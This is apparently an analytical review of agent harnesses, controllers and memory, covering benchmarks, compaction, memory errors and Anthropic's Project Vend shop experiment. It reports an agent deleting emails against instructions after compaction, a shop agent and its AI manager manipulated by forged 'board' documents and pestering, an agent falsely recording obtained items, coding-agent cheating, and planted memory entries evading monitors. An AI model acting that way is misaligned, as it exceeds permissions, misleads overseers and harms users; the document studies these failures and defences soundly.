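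The four control calls in each cycle don't obviously explain that poor start. If a coding worker makes 40 calls, the control calls are only 9% of the cycle. Four is a minimum, though, because a stage that rereads a report or inspects the code makes further calls, and Opus wrote many notes that it never used again. The staged controller may also assign more workers to explore and check the program early, which helps only if enough calls remain to fix what they find. Dahal and colleagues don't separate these causes. They conclude that staged control adds overhead and that its benefits take time to outweigh it, and their results fit that. A developer limited to 400 calls would have done better with the simple controller on Opus, and no worse on GPT-5.5.

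The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of how much computation a controller uses. A direct controller rereads its whole history at every decision, so each of its calls can be far longer than a staged controller's. Dahal and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about tokens or running time, and the ratio for either with GPT-5.5 could be well above or below five to one.

### Finding a correct answer and submitting it

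A run can fail because no worker ever produced a correct answer, or because one did and the controller submitted something else. Dahal and colleagues measure these separately. *Coverage* is the share of runs that contain a correct answer anywhere in memory. *Selection* is the share of those runs in which the controller submits a correct one:

*success rate = coverage × selection*

Suppose a controller handles 100 problems. In 80 of them at least one worker finds a correct answer, and in 72 of those the controller submits one. Coverage is 80%, selection is 90% and the success rate is 72%. Better selection could fix at most 8 of the 28 failures, so the developer should work on finding more correct answers. Now suppose a new version explores more widely, which raises coverage to 90% but produces so many candidates that selection falls to 80%. The success rate is still 72%, so a developer who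 looked only at that figure would miss both changes.

Meta-reasoning raised coverage in most of the settings that Dahal and colleagues could measure. The largest increases were with Gemini, by 20 points on the proofs and 10 on LongCoT-mini. They couldn't measure coverage on ProgramBench because they had no way to grade the unfinished programs.

Higher coverage doesn't prove that the controller chose better assignments, because a run with more attempts is more likely to include a correct one. On the proofs, Gemini's workers produced about twice as many outputs under meta-reasoning as under direct control. But the number of arrows in the artifact graph rose about tenfold, so workers were also building on earlier results far more often. Under direct control, the controller could also have passed on earlier results but mostly didn't. In one ARC-AGI-2 run, it ordered six independent attempts and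 four follow-ups, none of which led to a further step. Comparing coverage after the same number of worker outputs would show whether building on earlier work found more correct answers than fresh attempts.

Selection improved less consistently. Most runs finish with several candidates at the end of the longest chain of work, so Dahal and colleagues compared the controller's choice with a random pick from those candidates. If two of three final candidates are correct, a random pick succeeds 67% of the time, so a controller that submits a correct one gets credit for the other 33 points. With GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, meta-reasoning beat a random pick by 11 points on average, compared with 3 for direct control. On LongCoT-mini, the two controllers were about equal with Opus 4.8, and direct control was slightly better with Gemini.

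### Verdicts, confidence and second thoughts

A controller can choose well only if it can tell good work from bad. Each worker rates its confidence as high, medium or low at the end of its output, and the controller adds its own verdict in the *assess* stage. Dahal and colleagues scored both ratings with a measure equivalent to AUROC, counting tied pairs as half. With Gemini on the proofs, the workers' confidence scored 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the controller's verdicts scored 0.88.

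The same model produced both ratings, so having it read an answer again with a different prompt can be much more informative than asking the worker to rate its own answer. Part of the difference may come from ties, because the prompts include a warning that workers tend to claim high confidence even when their answer contains a subtle error. If nearly all workers claim high confidence, most pairs are ties and the score has to be close to 0.5. The gap was similar for Gemini on ARC-AGI-2, but it was smaller for the other two models and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini. Direct control records no verdicts, so these figures can't show that staged control judges answers better than direct control does.

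Meta's controller has an easier task than Vasudev and colleagues' critic, because it acts between assignments and never interrupts a worker. Every text a worker returns also stays in memory, so the controller can go back to an answer it underrated.

The agent can also abandon a correct answer. Meta-reasoning did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, although it did better in every other subject. Dahal and colleagues found signs in a sample of runs that further checking had unsettled answers that were already right. SOMA tries to catch the same fault within a single chain of thought. Meta's prompts may make the fault worse, since *assess* has instructions to default to continuing and to recommend stopping only if it has no doubt at all. An extra check usually finds something to fix in a long programming job, but on a chess problem with one right answer it may only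 add a wrong candidate.

### Three changes tested as one

Unlike direct control, the staged controller divides each decision into four stages, carries a compressed account instead of the full history, and can write notes and reread stored work. Dahal and colleagues tested these three changes together and acknowledge that they can't tell which of them matter. The instructions about when to stop also differ.

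Compression is a strong candidate explanation. On the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, direct control's history grew to more than a million characters, while the staged controller's account stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. Models are known to have trouble finding relevant information in very long inputs, and this may be why direct control stopped improving. Length is a weaker explanation on ProgramBench, where direct control levelled off most clearly but the histories differed in length by only a factor of a few.

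Changing how an agent's history is handled can improve its results substantially without any extra controller. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The score rose to 38.3% when the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensed the history as it grew. It would therefore be useful to add a direct controller with a condensed history to Meta's experiment, because the four stages would be unnecessary if that controller matched meta-reasoning.

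The evidence on notes is suggestive at most. On ARC-AGI-2 and LongCoT-mini, the controller reread its own notes more often than the workers' outputs. Among entries retrieved at least once, notes were read 4.4 to 9.8 times on average and worker outputs 1.9 to 3.3 times. That comparison favours the notes, because the harness gives *assess* each new worker output in full and doesn't count this as a reading. Many entries were never retrieved, and all three models wrote to memory more often than they read from it. The controller seems to rely on a few notes to guide the rest of the run, but nobody has tested whether the score falls without them.

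A compressed account can also lose or distort information. If *assess* wrongly records that a lemma is false, later stages will read only that conclusion unless one of them asks for the original argument. Dahal and colleagues list this as a weakness of the design, along with the risk that the controller abandons good partial work and never rereads it.

### Better controllers and better models

While Meta was testing its controller on these three models, companies were releasing stronger ones. ARC-AGI-2 scores can be used to compare the gains from the controller with the gains from stronger models, although the published scores don't all come from the same puzzles. Dahal and colleagues used 120 tasks, probably the public evaluation set, which is the same size. ARC Prize's leaderboard scores come from a separate, semi-private set.

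ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) helps connect the two because it covers both sets. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private set and 95.0% on the public set (114 of 120 puzzles), so the public set was somewhat easier for this model. Freely available puzzles can also end up in training data, which would favour newer models.

| System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
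| Opus 4.8 with direct control | 120, probably public | 77.5% |
| Opus 4.8 with meta-reasoning | 120, probably public | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with meta-reasoning | 120, probably public | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 91.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Semi-private | 94.2% |
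| GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% |

If Dahal and colleagues used the public puzzles, replacing direct control with meta-reasoning let Opus 4.8 solve three more of them, and replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, with no supervisor, added 21. The last four scores, from ARC Prize's *Results*, are higher than any that Dahal and colleagues obtained, even though they come from what appears to be the harder set.

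Reasoning settings may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.5's published score on ARC-AGI-2 at its highest reasoning setting was 85.0%, above the 79.2% it reached under Meta's controller. This doesn't show that the controller made GPT-5.5 worse, because the puzzles and the number of permitted attempts may have differed. But given the higher score, a developer should try letting one model think for longer before building a supervisor, which is much more complicated.

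A controller also has less room to raise benchmark scores as models improve. On ARC-AGI-2, meta-reasoning removed about 30% of the failures that Gemini had under direct control, 14% of GPT-5.5's and 11% of Opus 4.8's. GPT-6.2 fails 4.2% of the time. If the controller removed 11% to 30% of those failures, the score would rise by between half a point and 1.3 points, using up to 100 calls per puzzle.

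That only shows that ARC-AGI-2 has become too easy to reveal much about controllers. Evidence from other harnesses is mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models did better on this software engineering benchmark with Codex than with a bare command line. The advantage was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the later GPT-5.4, as expected if better models need less help. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 still gained 12 to 15 points, so the advantage shrinks with ability and not simply with a later release date.

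But capable models can still gain a lot from the right harness. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score when it could keep its reasoning. On a benchmark where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with the benchmark's own harness. Part of that improvement came from correcting grading errors, but the result was good enough for Princeton HAL to declare the benchmark solved.

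Meta tested three models from roughly the same generation, so its experiments can't show whether the controller helps better models less. Even among these three, weaker models didn't consistently gain more. On ProgramBench, Gemini had the lowest score and gained the least, while GPT-5.5 gained the most. The size of the gain seems to depend on what a model does badly when it directs itself, such as stopping too soon. A newer model that keeps working until every feature matches would leave the controller less to correct. ProgramBench is hard enough to test this if both controllers have the same instructions about stopping and make the same number of calls.

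## What stored memory adds, and how it goes wrong

Dahal and colleagues never ran Meta's controller without its notes, but other experiments have compared agents with and without memory. The benefit varies a lot with the kind of information stored and with what else supervises the agent.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most researchers take their names for these kinds of memory from CoALA, a framework for language agents that adapted the psychologist Endel Tulving's categories. Working memory is whatever is currently in the model's context window. Episodic memory holds records of particular past events, and semantic memory holds general facts about users or the world. CoALA also includes procedural memory, which holds learned skills.

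*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles returned goods. Each request is an episode, and after hundreds of them the agent might store a general rule, for example that customers who received damaged items within seven days get an express replacement. When a new request arrives, the harness loads the rule and the details of the case into working memory.

### SLEUTH: notes that the worker has to keep

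Suppose an agent has to find out who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the state where the performer of the album *Mingus Plays Piano* comes from. Each of the four facts is easy to look up, but the agent needs them in order. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, argues that agents fail at such questions because later search results bury their earlier findings. Liu's remedy, SLEUTH, is a prompt that makes the worker rewrite a set of notes after every search:

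- *Confirmed facts*, each with its source.
- *Active hypotheses*, which are possible answers, each with a confidence level and the numbers of the facts for and against it.
- *Open questions*, each with a proposed search and a priority.

The open question with the highest priority determines the next search. In the racing example, the worker recorded that Charles Mingus performed the album, that he was born in Arizona and that Phoenix is the state's largest city. It found the winner, Mario Andretti, on its eleventh turn. A worker using ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and tool use, retrieved the same four paragraphs. But it searched again for facts it had already found and used up its 20 turns without answering.

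Two small programs supervise the note-taking. One rejects any reply that lacks the three headings and prompts the worker to try again. Liu used it, along with a stricter prompt, only with GLM-5, an open model that kept to the format on about 15% of turns. On turn 14 of 20, if the notes contain at least two confirmed facts, the other program tells the worker to stop searching and answer from them.

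The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on 405 questions that each require four linked facts.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no notes | 42.0% | 37.8% |
| SLEUTH, general prompt | 53.1% | 29.9% |
| SLEUTH, stricter prompt and format check | – | 48.9% |

With the stricter prompt and the check, GLM-5 kept to the format on about 99% of turns and scored 19 points higher than with the general prompt. That gain overstates the value of the notes, because with the general prompt GLM-5 had scored 8 points below ReAct, which uses no notes. The gain over ReAct is 11 points, the same as Sonnet's. The check may account for little of the improvement, since the stricter prompt alone raised adherence to about 90%, but Liu gives no score for that version.

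Keeping notes only occasionally may do harm because of how the notes interact with the message on turn 14. Keeping notes made Sonnet more reluctant to commit to an answer. Without the message, it ran out of turns on 24.7% of the questions, compared with 17.8% under ReAct, and in 92% of those cases the right answer was already in its history. The message raised Sonnet's score from 49.1% to 53.1%. If GLM-5 rarely wrote its facts in the required format, the program would rarely have counted two of them, so the message would seldom have arrived.

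The same message barely helped a worker without notes, whose score rose from 42.0% to 42.2%. Notes without a format did not help either, at 41.7%. A list of sourced facts alone brought Sonnet to 49.9%, most of the way to the full system's score. A reminder to answer seems to work only when the worker has its evidence in a usable form.

Some of SLEUTH's gain on easier questions comes from how its answers are worded. Its prompt has an extra rule to copy the answer verbatim from the notes, and the scoring penalises additional words. On questions that link two facts, ReAct gave a correct but wordy answer 13.3% of the time and SLEUTH 8.1%, which accounts for about 5 of SLEUTH's 12 extra points. The two rates were equal on four-fact questions, so the result on those questions is more reliable.

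Liu found that GLM-5 with enforced notes beat Sonnet without notes, but goes too far in concluding from this that organisation matters more than raw capability. Sonnet with notes still beat GLM-5 with notes. GLM-5 also isn't clearly the weaker model here, since without notes it beat Sonnet by 64.6% to 60.2% on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark that Vasudev and colleagues also used.

### The dual-process agent: memory against control

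SLEUTH's notes last for one question. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) tests a memory that carries over from one task to the next and compares it with a supervisor that checks actions. The paper starts from SwiftSage, an agent with two models. Swift, the small, fast model, proposes the next action. Sage, the slower one, plans several actions ahead when Swift has difficulty.

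The memory module stores a short record after an informative step, such as one that raised the score or one that the environment rejected. If Swift fails to produce a valid action, the module retrieves up to three related records and Swift tries again. Sage can receive up to five records when it plans. The prompt presents the records as hints that the current situation can override.

The control module has a gate and a language model called the Critic. The gate compares each action with the list of currently valid actions, repairs small mismatches and drops other invalid actions. After each step, a program looks for signs of a stall, such as repeated actions that change nothing. If it finds any, the Critic may write up to five corrective actions, which must also pass the gate. The Critic can act up to three times per episode.

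Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira tested four versions on 30 kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| | Average score | Short tasks | Long tasks | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 51.7 | 57.7 | 50.9 | 24.0% |
| Memory only | 53.8 | 66.4 | 47.8 | 26.9% |
| Control only | 64.3 | 81.5 | 61.6 | 41.3% |
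| Both | 64.6 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 43.2% |

Control alone added 12.7 points and memory alone added 2.2, which supports the main claim that control during execution matters more than memory in this setting. The test conditions were favourable to memory, because the researchers filled the store beforehand with 60 practice episodes, two for each kind of task. With a weaker store, the score was 51.5, no better than with no memory.

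The results give less support to the further claim that memory becomes most useful once control has stabilised the agent. Memory added 2.2 points without control but only 0.3 with it, and since no error margins are given, the 0.3-point gain could be due to chance. On one task, adding memory to control lowered the score from 32.8 to 10.0.

The control module mostly blocks invalid actions. The gate dropped about 20 actions per episode, while the Critic intervened 1.35 times. This helps explain why control succeeded here when Vasudev and colleagues' critic mostly did harm. Blocking an action that the simulator would reject anyway can hardly spoil a good run, so the disruption rate stays near zero. But the gate relies on the simulator's list of valid actions, and a live website or an office network doesn't provide one.

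The Critic looks riskier. When Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira raised its limit from three calls to six, the average score fell to 53.0, which erased nearly all of the benefit of control. They take this as a warning against unlimited reflection. That fits the other evidence on interruptions, but some other difference between the runs, or chance, probably contributed to the fall. On short tasks, the score dropped by 19 points, although the Critic had averaged just 0.67 calls per episode under the old limit. If that count is complete, at most 22% of those episodes reached three calls, and only those could have used a fourth. To explain the whole drop, they would have had to lose about 84 points each on average.

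The advantage of control is probably still real, since the other three versions with a gate all scored between 63 and 65. The experiment is weaker evidence about memory in general, because these records describe single events and the system can't combine them into general rules like the one about damaged goods.

### SAMI: a knowledge base that users can correct

SAMI is an agent at Georgia Tech that introduces students in an online computer science degree to others with shared interests. Over 11,000 people used it in ten semesters. It reads students' introductory posts, uses ChatGPT to pick out details such as hobbies and locations, and stores them in a knowledge base. A program looks for matches. ChatGPT sometimes gets a detail wrong, such as recording Seoul as the home of a student who now lives in Atlanta. Every later recommendation for that student then relies on the mistake.

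Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, added a supervisor that acts when a student complains. It has a written model of SAMI's own process, which lists each task with its purpose, inputs, outputs and method. The correction takes five steps:

1. ChatGPT extracts the details that the student wants to change.
2. A program compares the complaint with the task descriptions and picks the most similar one. If none is similar enough, the process stops.
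3. The supervisor retrieves the student's stored data and original post. From these, ChatGPT judges whether SAMI invented a detail, missed one or misread one, or whether the student's circumstances have changed.
4. The supervisor looks up the repair function for the chosen task and applies it to that student's record.
5. SAMI sends the student an explanation of what it changed and why.

Here the student does the monitoring. The student knows where they live, so their correction gives the supervisor new evidence, which most other supervisors lack, instead of another reading of the same text.

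Kim and colleagues built 20 test cases from real student data, five for each of the four kinds of revision. They planted an error where the case needed one and wrote a short complaint for each case. The supervisor identified the task and the kind of error in 15 cases, updated the knowledge base correctly in 18, and gave a correct and complete explanation in all 20. Those same 15 cases were the only ones that succeeded on every measure. The failures came mostly from terse complaints such as "It's ML for Trading". When the complaints were more detailed, all 20 cases succeeded.

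This was an easy test of finding the faulty step, because the right task was the same every time. All four kinds of revision belong to one task, extracting details from posts, since the team had already used ordinary engineering to fix the errors in matching and in writing replies. Having only one task may also be why three repairs succeeded even though the supervisor had misdiagnosed the case, since the task alone determines which repair function the supervisor uses. The ten semesters of use aren't evidence for the correcting layer either, because Kim and colleagues had not yet deployed it when they published. They planned to do so in spring 2026, in a course of more than 500 students.

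### Entries that go out of date

SAMI starts a correction only when somebody notices a mistake, but an entry that was right when stored can become wrong without anybody noticing. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes semantic memory as stable knowledge that a system must still keep revising.

Many memory systems retrieve the entries whose wording is most similar to the question, which doesn't help them tell old entries from new ones. Suppose an agent stored that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and later stored that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both entries match a question about his current team. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested this kind of retrieval on 468 real facts that had changed over time, and it ranked an outdated version first for 53% of them.

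Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version was still in the results, and one of the two language models that had to answer from them did worse than it had without the sorting. In another comparison, two stores returned the same first entry for every question and differed only in the entries below it. When the models saw no dates, accuracy differed between the two stores by 30 points for one model and 66 for the other.

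Overwriting the old entry avoids the problem, as long as the system can tell when two entries concern the same fact. When the system matched entries by full name, 97.2% of current versions ranked first. This fell to 16.9% when later entries used a short form, such as a surname alone. A program that linked similar spellings reached 71.4%.

New information can make a stored fact outdated without mentioning it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. An assistant that is then asked for a commuting plan should not suggest the bicycle. Neither dating the entries nor overwriting old ones would help, because the two entries concern different subjects. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios. The models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best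 model handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it. The team proposes searching for affected entries whenever a new one arrives, and revising them then.

Outdated memory can be worse than none. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents whose memory stores only added entries did worse than an agent without memory once earlier facts were reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. SLEUTH's list of confirmed facts also only grows, which suits a fixed set of 20 paragraphs but would be a problem in a job that lasts weeks.

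### Summaries that drop a rule

When a long task fills the context window, many harnesses have a model summarise the history and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it often loses the instructions about how to work.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Meta's AI alignment director, Summer Yue, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message that told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

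The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction. The loss of the instruction therefore explains most of the deletions, but not all. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

Across a wider set of tests, summaries and other ways of shortening the history kept an average of only 17% of standing instructions. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping between 7% and 98% depending on the type of conversation. Wang and colleagues then tried storing the instructions in a separate list. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies out any standing instructions, and the harness attaches the list to the summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions. Compliance rose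 from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, though the main test offered the model two options, so 54% is close to chance.

Newer models lose fewer rules, but they still lose some. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on ProgramBench programs, with three rules against cheating in the task prompt. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Each later summary draws on an earlier one, so a lost rule doesn't come back. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5, even though the models had instructions to include constraints.

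Most task scores would not have revealed the loss of the rules. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens that compacted often enough to judge, earlier compaction barely changed the results, because the agent can reread its files to see what it has built. It can't recover the rules that way, since they exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found cheating, but it began before the first summary, so the lost rules can't have started it.

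They also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them, a far higher rate than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A supervisor that monitors progress would miss these omissions, because the agent can make good progress while editing a file the user had put off limits.

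A register takes few resources and is clearly worth having, but the 13 sessions with a repeated instruction show that the harness should also hold any deletion until the user approves it.

### False entries and planted ones

An entry can also mislead from the start. In one of Liu's examples, the worker had to identify a California city where someone went to work during the gold rush and name a neighbouring city. It recorded as a confirmed fact that Samuel Brannan had worked in San Francisco, which is true, then answered Daly City. The question was about Sacramento, which Brannan founded, and the correct answer was Rio Linda. Once the worker had recorded San Francisco, it never considered another reading. SLEUTH's format check could not have caught this because it examines the headings, not the reasoning. Liu suggests giving each fact a confidence level that falls when contrary evidence appears.

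Rewriting a stored note can make a doubtful claim look reliable. Suppose an agent reads on a supplier's web page that refunds need no approval, and saves a note that the claim came from that page. Later, the memory system merges several notes and keeps only "refunds need no approval". The agent may then treat the supplier's claim as company policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority collapse", and reports tests in which merging kept a claim but lost the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

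An attacker can use memory in the same way by planting a sentence in something the agent reads and saves. When that sentence affects a later task, a monitor may be unable to see where it came from.

In the tests of authority collapse, storing each entry with a label recording its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that the collapse had caused. This defence is promising because ordinary code can check the label before allowing a refund, whatever the entry's text claims. But the label does not show whether the entry is true, so it would have exposed the false record in Santos's tax pilot only if some component had reason to distrust the source.

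Limiting what each source can change also reduces the damage. A complaint to SAMI alters only the record of the student who sent it, so a false complaint would spoil only that student's introductions.

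## Project Vend: an AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

In Project Vend, customers with a convincing enough story could get an AI shopkeeper to change its prices, so the developers gave it an AI manager. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop sold real goods for real money, and many customers were employees trying to make the shopkeeper misbehave.

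### The shopkeeper alone

In the first phase, in 2025, a single agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Anthropic, the shop lost money, and its biggest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius also passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and briefly claimed to be a person in a blue blazer.

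Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A supervisor with a memory might prevent this sort of lapse. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

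### A manager with targets and a veto

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, describes the second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could collect payment before ordering, and it had instructions to check a requested product's price and delivery time before quoting either. A second agent, Clothius, handled custom merchandise such as T-shirts, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

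The manager was another Claude agent, named Seymour Cash. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that Claudius had given profit too little weight, so they wrote the manager a prompt that put profit first. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported back in a shared Slack channel. The manager also decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. In one message, it required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and banned profit margins below 50%.

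### What the numbers leave out

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash denied over a hundred requests for leniency, but Anthropic found that it approved about eight times as many, which implies an approval rate of about 89%. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs it only part of the price.

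Anthropic reports these changes as proportions, not dollar amounts, so together they could have raised or lowered profit. For example, if the shop used to give 100 discounts of $4 and 10 refunds of $20 each month, cutting the discounts by 80% would save $320, but tripling the refunds would cost an extra $400. If the shop had started with five refunds a month, tripling them would cost only an extra $200, and profit would rise.

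The 89% approval rate is also hard to interpret. It could be right if most requests were reasonable, and having to ask may have deterred Claudius from making worse ones. The founders' description is better evidence that the manager was too soft. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash would first insist on margins, Claudius would bring up a customer's difficult situation, and the manager would allow an exception. As they kept talking, their views converged.

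It is also impossible to say how much of the fall in discounts the manager caused. Anthropic credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, and adds that its staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. The models and tools also changed, the two phases were not clearly separated, and no comparable shop ran without a manager. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes an Anthropic chart showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Vasudev and colleagues' recovery and disruption rates would measure the manager's effect, but calculating them requires knowing what Claudius would have done with the same customers on its own.

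### What the agents discussed at night

The staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been messaging each other all night. In one exchange, the agents wrote in capital letters to celebrate 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, describing "eternal transcendence" and an "infinite pipeline" of sales. Petersson hypothesizes that after hours of this, the agents' context windows hold mostly their messages to each other, so they drift back towards being the helpful assistants they were trained to be.

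If that is right, the shared channel made the manager a worse monitor, because more and more of what it read was enthusiastic messages from the worker. Anthropic eventually curbed the habit with firmer prompts. A few lines of code could probably have done the same by pausing the channel after ten messages without a new order or customer enquiry.

### Procedures and pressure

Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes, but says the manager wasn't much help and might even have been a hindrance. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer product requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. With the checks, prices were higher and waits were longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares the checks to bureaucracy, in which a checklist preserves what an organisation has learned from its mistakes.

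The checks probably worked because they gave Claudius new information when it needed it, such as a supplier's price, which the customer's message doesn't contain. Claudius can't learn what a metal cube costs from a target of 100 sales a week, and the easiest way to meet that target may be to sell cheaply. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira's gate likewise seemed to do more good than their Critic.

Ordinary code could have enforced some of the manager's own rules. A 50% margin means charging at least twice what an item cost, and the inventory already listed what each item cost, so a program could have rejected any price under $80 for a cube that cost $40, whatever the customer had told Claudius. But it couldn't have decided whether a customer with a broken item deserved a refund, so some requests would still need a manager with judgement, or a person.

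The evidence for procedures has the same gap as the evidence against the manager. The checks depended on the new research tools, which Anthropic says also helped a lot, and nobody measured the two separately. Anthropic's opinion deserves some weight because it comes from people who watched the shop for months, but it isn't a measurement. Anthropic also considers Clothius a more successful addition than Seymour Cash, partly because Clothius had a clearly separate role and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. That reason supports dividing the work rather than supervising it.

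### Forged orders from the board

Anthropic then handed the shop to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, whose reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that Claudius started with $1,000 and could eventually place orders of up to $80 without human approval. At first it refused to buy a PlayStation 5. Then about 70 journalists gained access to its Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded it, over about 140 messages, to give everything away for two hours as an economic experiment. Another convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke company policy. Claudius later ordered the PlayStation, some wine and a live fish.

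Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, as it was meant to. Long replied with forged documents in which "the board" suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. The manager resisted for a while, then accepted the documents, and Claudius made everything free again. The trial ended after three weeks with the shop about $1,000 in debt.

The customers were seventy journalists looking for ways to break the shop, so the debt is weak evidence of how the system would do in ordinary trade. The trial is better evidence about the manager. It noticed the problem and chose the right remedy, but lost its authority when a person persisted with a false claim, which had also worked on Claudius.

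Something similar had already happened at Anthropic, when Claudius organised a vote on the manager's name. According to Latent Space, one participant persuaded Claudius that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, and it recorded 164,000 votes. Another Anthropic employee, Mihir, was elected chief executive in place of the AI manager, and the project's overseers had to restore control.

In both episodes, who was in charge could be disputed in a chat. The harness could instead keep a short list of people allowed to suspend the manager and require them to log in. A forged document then couldn't suspend the manager, so neither agent would have to judge whether it was genuine.

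### The shop after phase two

By the time of the 2026 interview, the shop ran on a newer Sonnet model and the two agents had divided the work. Seymour Cash developed new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Backlund said that Claudius had become better at avoiding low quotes, so it needed less restraint from a manager. In Sourati and colleagues' results, orchestration likewise helped most when a model had a bad habit to correct.

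The manager's orders still didn't always arrive in time. Seymour Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour Cash was going to buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the purchase before reading the message. Seymour Cash then complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders. An instruction in a chat can't stop an action already under way, so the harness would need to control the purchase, for example by letting only one agent at a time place orders.

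*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since put lead agents in charge of sub-agents at whole shops and cafés. In a separate test, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to mislead a newer agent called Vendo. One sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and said a request was officially approved, and Vendo rejected it. This may be progress since the newsroom trial, but Petersson's reaction suggests that the letter asked for illegal goods, which a model might refuse no matter who had approved them. A request for free snacks would not give it the same reason to refuse.

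Vendo had more trouble when it received dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded in its notes that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It ordered everything the night before the event. A manager that relied on those notes would have had no reason to intervene.

### Whether a shared model means shared faults

Anthropic says the manager, Seymour Cash, was weak because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Both made a mistake over onions, for example, when an engineer asked Claudius about fixing a price in advance for a large purchase in January. Seymour Cash praised the idea and wrote terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. A staff member then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and Seymour Cash cancelled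 the plan.

Shared faults can cancel most of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose that, of 100 stories customers tell, 20 would fool Claudius and 20 would fool the manager. If the two are fooled independently, about four stories will get past both. If the same 20 stories fool both, the manager stops none of them, although it is as accurate as in the first case.

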